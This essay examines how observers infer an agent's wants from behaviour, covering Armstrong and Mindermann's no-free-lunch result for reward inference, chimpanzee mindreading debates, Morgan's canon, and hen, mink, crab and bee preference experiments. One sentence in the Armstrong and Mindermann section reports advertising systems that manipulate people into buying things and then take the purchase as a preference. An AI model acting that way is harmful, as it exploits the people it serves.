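Sen's guest chooses sensibly, given what she wants and the manners she follows. Inferring a subject's reasons is harder when the observer can't assume this. The AI researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because some AI systems are meant to learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system shouldn't assume that people always choose well, since someone who loses a chess game usually wanted to win it.

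Armstrong and Mindermann divide the source of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, based on how much the agent values it. A *planner*, p, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer can see at most the policy. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up, so further observation would add nothing.

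Even so, the observer cannot infer the reward function from the policy, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy.

Researchers have tested which floors hens choose. In a hypothetical test, a hen can stand on wire mesh or wood shavings, and she always stands on the mesh. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

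| Explanation | Value of mesh to the hen | Value of shavings to the hen | How the hen chooses | Where she stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes mesh and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Mesh |
| She dislikes mesh and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Mesh |
| She has no preference and follows a reflex | 0 | 0 | Steps on mesh whatever the values | Mesh |

A farmer who wanted to treat her well would draw a different conclusion from each row. If the first is right, he should keep the mesh. If the second is right, the mesh makes her miserable and he should remove it. If she is only following a reflex, the choice of floor doesn't matter to her.

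Suppose the farmer heats the mesh and the hen moves to the shavings. This refutes the reflex in the table, which would have kept her on the hot mesh. But a reflex that switches off when her feet get hot fits both observations. So do a hen that likes cool mesh and dislikes hot mesh, and a hen with the opposite preferences that always chooses what she likes least. An experiment can refute any one version of an explanation, but another version will always fit the results. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the policy already includes what the hen does on hot mesh, and all three kinds of explanation fit it.

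Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally do, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of them, a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity. If a pair explains the hen's behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that produces the behaviour needs only a short addition to produce any of the three pairs in the table. For the first pair, the addition gives a value of 1 to whatever the hen does and 0 to everything else, with the instruction to take the highest value. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be.

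The same reasoning applies to the true explanation, whatever it is. If we reverse the sign of every value and make the planner treat each value as its opposite, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The reversals add only a few characters to the program, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that for humans the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They argue this informally and label it a conjecture. A true account of a person would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Describing a person's behaviour as a reflex only requires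 listing what she does, without any such detail. The argument also assumes that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. It is weaker for a hen choosing between two floors, where the sensible explanation is one of the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity at least keeps it among the candidates.

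These ambiguities matter in practice for systems that act on people's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying things and then infer that those people like what they bought. They also borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that if a system cannot identify a person's reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

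Nobody believes in the perverse hen, who hates food but eats whenever a sensible hen would. Natural selection would not have eliminated her, because it acts on what animals do, and the two hens behave identically. One reason to reject her is that a state which always draws a hen towards something cannot be dislike. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what disliking is, and watching hens did not establish it.

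### Chimpanzees and the logical problem

The dispute about what chimpanzees know of other minds reached a similar point in the early 2000s. Psychologists use *mindreading* to mean the ability to predict and explain others' behaviour from what those others see, know or want. *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) includes the philosopher Robert Lurz's definitions of two contrasting hypotheses. The mindreading hypothesis is that chimpanzees have concepts such as seeing and apply them to others to predict their behaviour. The behaviour-reading hypothesis is that they have no such concepts and rely on what they know about how behaviour relates to observable circumstances.

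Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that the experiments then in use could not show whether chimpanzees reason about what others know or only about how others behave. One experiment they criticised was a study by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food hidden in one of two cups. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant had not watched the hiding. It was also more willing to try when one dominant watched the hiding and a different one then took its place. Povinelli and Vonk call the first dominant Joe and the second Mary. A mindreading subordinate might reason that Mary did not see the food being hidden, so she does not know where it is. A behaviour-reading subordinate might reason that Mary was not there facing the food, so she probably won't go for it. Either way, the subordinate would behave the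 same.

Even a carefully designed test has this difficulty. A chimpanzee cannot directly detect what others see, so if it reasons about seeing, it has to infer it from something observable, such as open eyes turned towards the food, and then predict behaviour from that inference. If it knows that eyes in this position lead to seeing the food, and that seeing the food leads to going for it, it also knows that eyes in this position lead to going for the food. A sceptic can always say that the chimpanzee used only this direct link between eyes and behaviour. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*.

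Povinelli and Vonk think chimpanzees form abstract ideas about behaviour rather than responding mechanically to stimuli. A chimpanzee that sees pursed lips and bristling hair, for example, recognises a threat and expects a charge. They hypothesise that humans inherited the same ability and then evolved another, which interprets behaviour in terms of mental states. If so, people would see mindreading in chimpanzees even if there were none, because the two species would behave alike. The hypothesis explains how everyone could be mistaken about chimpanzees, without providing evidence that they are.

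Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test to distinguish between these possible reasons, adapted from an idea of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee first puts a red bucket and a blue bucket over her own head and finds that she can see through only the blue one. She then begs from two people, one wearing each bucket, whom she has never seen wear them. If she prefers the person in the blue bucket, she cannot be relying on past observation of how people behave in buckets, and they would be highly confident that she was thinking about what the person could see.

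Their confidence seems too high. A chimpanzee with a red bucket on her head bumps into things and misses what others are doing. She could learn from this that the red bucket makes its wearer helpless, and expect a person wearing it to be helpless too, without having any concept of seeing. The test still excludes one important source of behavioural rules.

Lurz also thinks a better experiment can solve the problem. He proposes testing whether a chimpanzee can distinguish how something looks to another animal from how it really is. In an invented example, a pane of glass might make the smaller of two pieces of food look larger, but only from the dominant's side. A subordinate that considered how the food looked to the dominant would expect it to go for the smaller piece, while one that merely tracked which food lay in the dominant's line of gaze would expect it to go for the piece that was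 really larger. But if the subordinate had itself looked through the glass, a sceptic could credit it with a rule about how animals behave behind that kind of glass.

The philosopher Marta Halina thinks the search for one decisive experiment is a mistake. In *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015), she compares the logical problem to what Carl Hempel called in 1958 the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory about something unobservable successfully connects one set of observations with another, one can drop the unobservable thing and keep only the connection. Physicists could do this with electrons and state only which instrument readings follow which others, but few people think this shows that electrons don't exist. Sceptics treat the chimpanzee as the theorist and argue that it could predict behaviour from what it observes, without attributing mental states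 to others. Since the same reasoning applies to any successful mindreader, including humans, Halina argues that it cannot count specially against chimpanzees.

She proposes considering many experiments together. In any one experiment, seeing goes along with a particular observable cue, but the cue differs between experiments. Chimpanzees have treated others as unable to see when the others' eyes were closed, when their heads were turned and when an opaque barrier stood in the way. In a study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, the chimpanzees could not use anyone's looking behaviour and had to take account of what a person would be able to see. If the only thing these situations have in common is whether the other individual can see, the chimpanzees are probably responding to that.

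Lurz points out that many of the results would also follow if chimpanzees reasoned about a "direct line of gaze". Halina replies that the experimenters have controlled for this and that no single cue runs through all the cases. Her second point is weaker than it looks, because an unobstructed line from open eyes to the food is missing whenever the eyes are closed, the head is turned or a barrier is in the way. To explain the other experiments, though, the sceptic has to include lines of gaze that existed earlier and lines that could exist but do not yet. A chimpanzee that kept track of all these lines, and used them to predict what others would do, would have something very like the concept of seeing.

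Halina also argues that if sceptics present behaviour-reading as a serious empirical hypothesis, the problem is ordinary underdetermination. Scientists in every field handle this by comparing how well hypotheses predict new findings and fit with other knowledge. She cites Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who complain that the behaviour-reading account "predicts" results only after researchers have found them, by adding a new rule each time.

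This is a good answer to the claim that the experiments provide no evidence even in principle. Whether it shows that chimpanzees read minds depends partly on what counts as mindreading. Halina uses a modest definition taken from the sceptics Derek Penn and Povinelli. By this definition, an animal reads minds if it has some internal variable that reliably tracks another's cognitive state and uses that variable to infer changes in that state. She accepts that this will not satisfy people who require more. Povinelli and Vonk ask whether the chimpanzee attributes an experience of seeing to another individual, and an animal could meet Halina's definition without doing that.

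Povinelli and Henley (2020) raise a related doubt about tests of reasoning in tool use. Researchers assume that a task is similar enough to an animal's past experience for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough that the animal cannot solve it from past experience. They have no principled way to set this balance. The same doubt applies to Sultan, who had handled many objects before he was tested with a box under a banana.

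### Morgan's canon as a tie-breaker

When two explanations fit an animal's behaviour equally well, comparative psychologists have traditionally chosen between them with a rule from the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. His canon forbids explaining the behaviour by a higher psychological process if one lower in the scale of "psychological evolution and development" can fairly explain it. Under this rule, psychologists would presumably attribute the imaginary hen's behaviour to a reflex and, it seems, the chimpanzees' to behaviour-reading.

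The canon is justified only if there is some reason to think that lower explanations are more often true. Andrews (2020), in *How to Study Animal Minds*, reviews the philosophical criticism and concludes that psychologists should drop the canon. Nobody has given a satisfactory account of "higher" and "lower". Textbooks usually take "lower" to mean learning by association, but some theories of association now involve internal representations, which makes the distinction less clear. And when the evidence does not favour either of two explanations, the canon requires scientists to accept the lower one, although they would ordinarily keep an open mind.

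Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either hypothesis, because people count it in different ways. The philosopher Elliott Sober sets out the two hypotheses as causal chains, which *Snipping or Editing?* reproduces. In the mindreading chain, the dominant's behaviour leads to the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour, then to its beliefs about the dominant's mind, and then to its own behaviour. The behaviour-reading chain leaves out the beliefs about the dominant's mind, so it has one step fewer and looks simpler.

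The psychologist Andrew Whiten reaches the opposite conclusion by considering many situations at once. Suppose that four cues each indicate that a rival can see, and that a chimpanzee may respond in three ways. Linking every cue directly to every response takes twelve links. If all four cues lead to a single intermediate state, such as the belief that the rival can see, and that state leads to the three responses, seven links are enough. This saving supports the existence of some intermediate state, but doesn't show what the state represents. Povinelli and Vonk already accept that chimpanzees have such states, and say that the states may represent patterns of behaviour.

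Sober has also tried to support the mindreading hypothesis with the criteria statisticians use to choose between models, which penalise a model for each number that has to be adjusted to fit the data. Andrews reports that Sober thinks the data do not yet support an argument from simplicity on either side. Sober's alternative to the canon is plain empiricism. Simon Fitzpatrick proposes a more explicit rule, that we should not accept any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Under that rule, explaining the hen's behaviour by a reflex requires evidence just as explaining it by a preference does.

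Irina Mikhalevich argues that the canon can also distort research by leading psychologists to spend their effort on simple models. They refine these, drop the complex explanation as soon as a simple model fits, and never develop a complex model good enough to compete. The simple models then look more successful than they are.

Pfungst rejected the claim that Clever Hans could count because the horse got the answers wrong when nobody present knew them. He did not reject it because counting was a higher process, though teachers often present the case as a victory for Morgan's canon. The canon is a useful reminder to think of simpler explanations and test them, but a poor reason to believe them untested. Believing them wrongly could harm a hen's welfare, since a farmer who mistakes the hen's behaviour for a reflex will ignore something the hen cares about.

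### Dennett's alternative

The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected an assumption behind all of this, that there is a hidden fact about the subject's reasons which behaviour fails to reveal. He proposed predicting behaviour by taking the *intentional stance*. One treats the subject as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On his view, if this reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, the subject really has those beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. They are, in Andrews's summary, real patterns in what the subject does, and they need not correspond to separate physical causes inside it.

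This account rules out the perverse hen because it starts by assuming that the hen acts sensibly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that assumption fixes the planner, so an observer can infer her reward function from her behaviour. The hen might still be acting on reflex. If "she steps on mesh whatever happens" predicts everything she does about floors, then saying that she wants mesh adds nothing to the prediction. But if she also walks round an obstacle to reach the mesh, or squeezes through a gap she has never used, then assuming that she wants it predicts behaviour that the reflex does not.

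Dennett's approach gives no way to choose between two interpretations that predict equally well. Suppose "the chimpanzee thinks its rival can see the food" and "the chimpanzee thinks the food is in its rival's line of gaze" gave the same predictions in every possible situation. Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them right. This is quite plausible for the chimpanzee, since the two descriptions may then differ only in wording.

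Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, which its programmers had filled in beforehand with a sensible answer to every possible exchange. From outside, it would be indistinguishable from a thoughtful speaker, but most people feel that the machine, unlike the speaker, has no reasons for what it says. It is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's third case, a planner that ignores the reward function and simply produces the behaviour. The machine's behaviour doesn't settle how it works. Someone could object that such a table would be too large to exist, so in practice anything that talks so well must work in some other way, but they would then be accepting that how the machine works is relevant.

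### What can break the tie

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what it is reasonable to want and how it is reasonable to pursue it. One such assumption is that animals mostly move towards what they like, which is enough to dismiss the perverse hen. But it has exceptions. A moth circling a lamp probably isn't enjoying it. Human judgements about what is reasonable also vary. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Experimenters therefore have to state which assumptions their conclusions depend on, so that others can check whether the conclusions hold without them.

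Given some assumptions, changing the situation can distinguish between reasons that fit the same behaviour. Putting a second apple in the basket distinguishes a guest with good manners from a guest who dislikes apples, provided that she acts on her tastes and her manners in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more elaborate example about a poker player called Alice. Her two kings and the cards on the table give her a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice must either call, in which case they compare hands, or fold and let Bob take the money. She calls, and two opposite motives could explain why. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and have concluded from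 his manner that he has the tens.

We could test which reason Alice has by letting her see Bob's cards in another hand. She should call when she knows she will win if she wants money, or when she knows she will lose if she wants Bob to be happy. This again assumes that she plays sensibly to get what she wants. If she wanted money but had the rules backwards, she would also call on the losing hand.

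The other way to find out a subject's reasons is to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice as a short computer program, in two versions. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who read the program could tell which version it was, even if both had made the same move, provided the labels were accurate. A programmer could call any variable "chance of winning", but the variable shows what Alice is after only if it represents her chance of winning. Brains and the billions of numbers inside a language model have no such labels. To decide what an internal state represents, a researcher has to find out what produces it and what it affects, and make further assumptions about how states with those causes and effects relate to what the subject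 wants.

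## What animals choose and what they will pay for it

Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) described egg-laying hens crowded into small wire "battery" cages. According to the animal scientist Ian Duncan, the public outrage led the British government to form a committee under Professor Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. One question was what sort of floor hens would prefer to stand on. By the usual account, the committee thought that fine hexagonal netting (ordinary chicken wire) was hard on the birds' feet, and recommended a heavier rectangular mesh instead.

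A *preference test* offers a subject two or more options and records which it takes, how often or for how long. In 1973 Hughes and Black ran one with hens, letting them move freely between different floors. The hens seemed mostly indifferent, but they preferred the fine hexagonal mesh to the coarse rectangular one, possibly because finer mesh supports a bird's foot at more points.

In the government's reply to the report, the agriculture minister Fred Peart noted that the committee had offered its housing standards as judgements without scientific backing, which might soon need revising (Hansard, 1966). He declined to make most of them law for that reason. So the experts had not claimed to know, though people like to tell this as a story of hens proving them wrong. The hens' choice also showed only which of two wire floors they would rather stand on, and they may have disliked both.

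### Familiar cages and strange runs

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), the zoologist Marian Dawkins proposed using preference tests to help answer that question. She first gave hens continuous access to both a battery cage and a large indoor pen. To her surprise, they showed no preference. The pen also had wood shavings on the floor, but Dawkins suggested that the hens might not have found it different enough from the cage, since both were bare and indoors.

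She then offered a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived outside strongly preferred the run. Hens from battery cages came to prefer it too, but only after they got used to it. Someone who tested only battery hens, and only on the first day, could have concluded that hens like battery cages.

Dawkins meant to test which place a hen would rather be in. A battery hen on her first day may have chosen the cage because she knew it and the run was strange to her. Familiarity might also explain why the outdoor hens chose the run. But the battery hens switched to the run once they had tried it, while the outdoor hens kept choosing it, so familiarity is unlikely to be the only reason for the hens' choices.

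An unfamiliar apparatus can affect tests on other animals as well. *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences* (2025) reports that researchers measure fish preferences better if they first let the fish get used to the apparatus and then test them in groups. However, a fish in a group may follow its companions instead of choosing independently.

Factors other than experience also make the results vary. The Brambell Committee wanted every animal to have at least enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, as *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals* recounts. Researchers have found it harder to say how much hens value space beyond that. In *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, Dawkins (1978) found that hens would rather enter a small cage with grass on the floor than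 a larger one with a wire floor. She concluded that farmers could improve cages considerably even without making them much bigger.

Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, trained hens to work for what they wanted and found nearly the opposite. Their hens put a low priority on litter compared with a larger cage. The two results may not conflict, because grass differs from litter, and walking into a cage differs from working to change it. Faure (1994), in *Choice tests for space in groups of laying hens*, found that some groups, or at least some individuals, may prefer a small cage. Cages can also be larger in different ways. *Effects of Enclosure Size on the Preferences of Juvenile Chinchillas (Chinchilla lanigera)* (2025) describes separate tests of a cage with twice the floor area, a taller cage, and a cage with both.

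### Three ways of offering a choice

Sumpter, Foster and Temple (2002), in *Assessing Animals' Preferences*, compare three methods, drawing mostly on work at their own research centre in New Zealand.

The simplest preference test is the *free-access test*, which Hughes and Black used. The animal moves freely between the options, and the experimenter records how long it spends with each. An animal wandering at random will spend more time in the larger space, so the times can suggest a preference that does not exist. In *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens' startle responses* (2019), hens could move between a large pen with perches, sand and peat and a plain pen a sixth of its size. The researchers adjusted the times for the difference in area, and put food and water on the border so that hungry hens had no reason to favour either side.

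In a *T-maze test*, the animal walks up a corridor, turns left or right, and then spends a set period with whatever it finds there. Some experimenters give each animal a single choice. If 80 per cent turn left, the other 20 per cent may prefer what is on the right, or may have turned right for no particular reason. Giving each animal many choices helps to distinguish these possibilities.

Individuals can also base their choices on different features. *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens* tested whether hens would rather lay on plastic or metal mesh, using 24 hens in cages with two nest hollows each. Unexpectedly, some hens chose by the floor and others by the nest's location, so an average over all 24 would have described neither group well.

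Free-access and T-maze tests tend to give all-or-nothing results. In 1983 Matthews measured dairy cows' food preferences in another way, then offered the cows pairs of foods. When they strongly preferred one food, they ate all of it and none of the other on 34 of 35 occasions. When they had a slight preference or none, they usually finished the food on a particular side and then finished the other, so the test did not distinguish a slight preference from no preference.

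The third method, the *concurrent schedule*, can measure how strong a preference is. A hen faces two lit keys. Pecking one occasionally gives her a few seconds with one food, and pecking the other does the same for another food. A timer makes each reward available after an unpredictable interval, and it stays available until she pecks that key. Because food may be available at either key, she benefits from trying both, even if she much prefers one. How she divides her pecks between them then indicates the strength of her preference.

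Psychologists analyse the results with an equation called the generalised matching law:

log(B₁/B₂) = a log(r₁/r₂) + log c

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, or the time the hen spends pecking at each, and r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of rewards she gets from them. The number *a* measures how strongly her pecking responds to a difference in the number of rewards. The number *c*, called *bias*, covers everything else that draws her to one key over the other.

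Some of that bias may have nothing to do with the food. The hen may find one key easier to reach, or tend to turn left. The experimenter therefore splits the bias into two parts:

log c = log b + log q

The number b is the bias that comes from the apparatus and the hen's habits, and q is her preference between the foods. The experimenter measures b by putting the same food behind both keys.

If both keys give equal numbers of rewards, r₁/r₂ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the term containing a disappears. If the hen then pecks left 200 times and right 100 times, c is 2, which looks like a twofold preference for the food on the left. But if she pecks left 125 times for every 100 on the right when both sides have the same food, b is 1.25. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers, so q is 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, and part of the apparent preference for the food was a preference for the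 left side.

Correcting for side bias can also increase a measured preference. Flevill (2002) gave six hens plain wheat on both sides, and on average they pecked the left key about 0.7 times as often as the right. When puffed wheat replaced the plain wheat on the right, they pecked left about 4 times as often as right. Correcting for their bias to the right raises this preference for plain wheat to nearly 6 to 1. When the right-hand food was honey-coated puffed wheat, the same correction raises the preference for plain wheat from about 2.8 to 1 to 4 to 1.

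A preference of 1.6 is a ratio of pecks, not a measure of how much more the hen enjoys one food than another. Sumpter and colleagues claim only that such numbers at least rank an animal's preferences. Matthews found some evidence that they can also predict the size of a preference. He compared six kinds of silage with crushed barley and gave each food a value based on how often cows pressed a plate for it. When he later paired foods that he had not paired before, these values predicted both the direction and the size of the cows' preferences. Values based on time instead of presses predicted only the direction, probably because some foods take longer to chew. His success with presses is a good reason to think that a cow's choices depend on something like a single value for each food, but it doesn't show what eating the food is like for the cow.

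Experimenters have also used concurrent schedules to measure dislike. Hens would not learn to turn off pure tones as loud as 120 decibels, but they did avoid some recorded natural sounds, above all the sound of hens in a commercial shed at feeding time. When McAdie and colleagues played sounds while a hen was working at one of two keys, she pecked that key less, and the louder the sound, the stronger the effect. She may simply have preferred silence. With white noise, the hens spent almost as much time at the noisy key but pecked more slowly, much as animals do when they receive electric shocks. McAdie took this as evidence that white noise was aversive and not just less attractive than silence. That is a sensible inference, though a noise that distracted a hen without distressing her might also slow her down.

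A test can show that an animal consistently prefers something without showing why. In a study by Walker (1996), six hens on their way to food had to wait for a minute beside either an empty box or a box holding a hen from a neighbouring cage. All six pecked more to wait beside the other hen. Sycamore (2001) later found that hens generally chose to wait beside a hen that ranked above them in the pecking order. The pecks do not show whether they liked the company of a dominant hen or felt safer when they could see where she was.

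### Duncan's objections

Between 1978 and 1987 Ian Duncan raised several objections to preference tests, and Sumpter and colleagues accept that they apply to all three methods.

One limit of preference tests is that preferences are relative. An animal that prefers A to B may like both or dislike both, so the test cannot show that it suffers with B. For the same reason, *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (2019) warns against concluding that an animal suffers without an item because it prefers to have it. Adding more options helps only a little. If a hen ranks ten floors, the experimenter learns which of the ten she likes best, but even that floor may hurt her feet.

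Duncan also pointed out that time is a poor measure of importance. A hen may spend 5 per cent of her day in one place and 95 per cent in another and need both equally. He gave the example of the nest box. A hen spends little time laying, but having a suitable place to do it may matter a great deal to her. A free-access test that ranked places by time spent would put the nest box near the bottom.

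Finally, animals do not always choose what is good for them. Van Rooijen raised this objection in 1982. People smoke, and an animal may eat a food that makes it ill. This is partly because animals often take a small reward now over a larger one later. *Implications of stress for animal welfare and animal-based research* (2025) makes the same point and gives the example of animals that eat until they are obese.

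Dawkins later answered this last objection in her account of welfare. She proposed asking whether an animal is healthy and whether it has what it wants. A vet can judge an animal's health without relying on its choices, so a hen that would eat herself ill is no longer a problem for the account. But we still need a way to find out how much an animal wants something.

### Raising the price

Dawkins borrowed a method from economics in a 1983 paper, "Battery hens name their price". When prices double, people go on buying bread but buy fewer cinema tickets. A *demand test* applies this idea to animals by raising the work needed to obtain something and measuring how much of it the animal still obtains.

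Economists measure the response by the *elasticity* of demand. If the price goes from P₁ to P₂ and the amount bought goes from Q₁ to Q₂, then:

elasticity = log(Q₂/Q₁) ÷ log(P₂/P₁)

Suppose a hen has to peck a key 10 times to open the door to a room, and she visits it 40 times. The experimenter then raises the requirement to 20 pecks. If she still makes 36 visits, the elasticity is log(0.9) ÷ log(2), about −0.15, and her total rises from 400 pecks to 720. If she makes only 12 visits, the elasticity is log(0.3) ÷ log(2), about −1.7, and her total falls to 240 pecks. An elasticity of −1 would mean that she halved her visits and did the same amount of work as before. Demand that changes less than this is *inelastic*, and Dawkins took inelastic demand as a sign that an animal needs something.

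The result of a test depends on the situation as well as on the animal. A hen would stop working for food if the experimenter put free food in another room, although she would need it as much as ever. When access takes more effort, an animal may come less often but stay longer each time, so counting visits exaggerates its loss of interest. The same animal may also work harder on some days than on others. Dawkins found that hens normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire cage with food, but reversed this choice if they had been without food beforehand, as *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (2020) recounts.

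One solution is to compare how hard an animal works for something with how hard it works for food, which every animal needs. In 2003 Cooper and Appleby used this approach to test Duncan's point about the nest box, which would score poorly if judged by hours of use. They found that shortly before laying, hens worked harder to reach a nest than to reach food after four hours without it.

The best-known demand test used farmed mink. Wild mink hunt in and around water, but fur farms keep them in small cages with no water to swim in. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough (2001) gave 16 mink access to seven extra compartments, including one with a pool, one with a second nest and one with a raised platform. The mink had to push through a door to reach each compartment, and the experimenters gradually added weight to the doors. One compartment was empty, to measure how hard the mink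 would push for extra space alone. On several economic measures, the mink valued the pool most.

Mason and colleagues then shut the mink out of some of the compartments for a day at a time and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Losing the pool raised cortisol about as much as going without food, while losing the second nest or the empty compartment did not raise it. This partly answers Duncan's objection that preferences are only relative, because a rise in cortisol is evidence about an animal's state without the pool, not just its ranking of the options.

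The mink in this experiment had got used to a pool and then lost it, and they could probably tell that it was still there behind the door, so the experiment doesn't show that every mink on a fur farm misses swimming. An animal that has never seen a pool may be no worse off without one, or it may have an urge to swim that it can't satisfy. The European Food Safety Authority discusses such urges in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), where it distinguishes behavioural needs from mere wants. A need in this sense arises mainly from causes inside the animal. Hens on bare wire mesh, for example, will go through the motions of dust bathing even though there is no dust.

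Demand tests give only mixed support to the idea that hens suffer without dust. In 2000 Tina Widowski and Duncan had hens push a weighted door to reach peat. Hens that had gone without litter did not reliably push harder than hens kept with it. Widowski and Duncan suggested that hens may bathe in dust for pleasure rather than to relieve suffering. If they are right, taking away the dust still deprives the hen of a pleasure, but that is less urgent than distress.

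### Wanting without liking

Widowski and Duncan's suggestion assumes that an animal works for something because it will enjoy it. Research by the psychologist Kent Berridge and others suggests that wanting and enjoyment can each occur without the other.

When a rat tastes sugar, it licks its lips and sticks out its tongue, much as a human baby does. When it tastes something bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Berridge treats these movements as a measure of *liking*, which he distinguishes from *wanting*, the motivation to get something. In 1989 he, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed most of the nerve fibres that supply rats' forebrains with dopamine, a chemical messenger. The rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. In 2003 Susana Peciña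 and colleagues found more wanting without more liking in mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. These mice ran faster towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice, but showed no more of the facial movements that indicate liking when they tasted it.

How many times an animal will peck, or how heavy a door it will push, therefore measures how much it wants something. Animals usually like what they want, so a demand test is also some evidence of liking, but that evidence is weakest where wanting and liking are most likely to differ, as in addiction. A mink that pushes hard to reach a pool certainly wants to get in, but that doesn't show whether it enjoys the swim. Frustration at a locked door could be bad for the mink even if swimming gave it little pleasure.

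The facial movements don't prove that the animal feels anything either. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed in 1978 that rats still make them after surgery has disconnected the brainstem from the higher parts of the brain, and Berridge distinguishes this measurable "liking" from conscious pleasure. So there are at least three things to separate: an animal's motivation to get something, its reaction to having it, and any pleasure it feels. The tests give direct evidence only about the first two.

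Dawkins concluded in *Why Animals Matter* (2012) that the case for animal welfare should not depend on claims about consciousness, which scientists cannot yet establish. Researchers can answer her two questions, about health and about what animals want, by observation and measurement. Duncan has long argued that welfare is a matter of what animals feel, and that health and preferences matter because they affect feelings. The question of feeling remains even under Dawkins's approach, since most people care whether a hen gets what she wants partly because they think she feels something when she doesn't.

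### Crabs and bees that accept some harm

Whether crabs and insects feel is a more open question. One common source of evidence is the *motivational trade-off*, a choice in which the subject must accept more of something bad to get more of something good.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) tested hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells. They put some crabs in periwinkle shells, which these crabs prefer, and others in top shells, and gave some of each group small electric shocks inside the shell. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left periwinkle shells than top shells. Most of the shocked crabs stayed. When the experimenters then offered these crabs a new shell, they were more likely to move into it than unshocked crabs were, and they spent less time inspecting it first.

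A fixed reflex would have driven the crabs out of both kinds of shell equally. A shock might feel different in each kind of shell, since the shells vary in shape and fit, but a later experiment by Barry Magee and Elwood (2016) makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They added the smell of a predator to the water, which changed the risk of going outside but not the shell, and shocked crabs became less likely to leave.

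Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) gave bumblebees a similar choice. Some feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution and stood on pads heated to 55°C, hot enough to harm a bee. Others were unheated and held solutions of between 10 and 40 per cent. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones were just as sweet. The less sweet the unheated feeders were, the more the bees fed from the heated ones. The bees used what they had learned about the feeders' colours to decide, so the trade-off must have involved their brains and not just a change in how sensitive their feet were.

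These are good experiments, and they rule out the old idea that such animals respond to harm only by reflex. But a very short rule could produce the same pattern without the animal feeling any pain. Suppose a bee scores each feeder by its sugar percentage, subtracts 15 if the feeder is hot, and goes to the one with the highest score. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar scores 25, so the bee will choose an unheated feeder at 40 or 30 per cent, but the hot one when the unheated feeders hold 20 or 10 per cent. If its scores vary a little from visit to visit, its behaviour will shift gradually, as the real bees' behaviour did.

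Organisms much simpler than bees make trade-offs too. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell without nerves, and few people think it feels pain. It avoids light, which harms it, but Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman reported in 2010 that it will grow into the light to reach food that is good enough.

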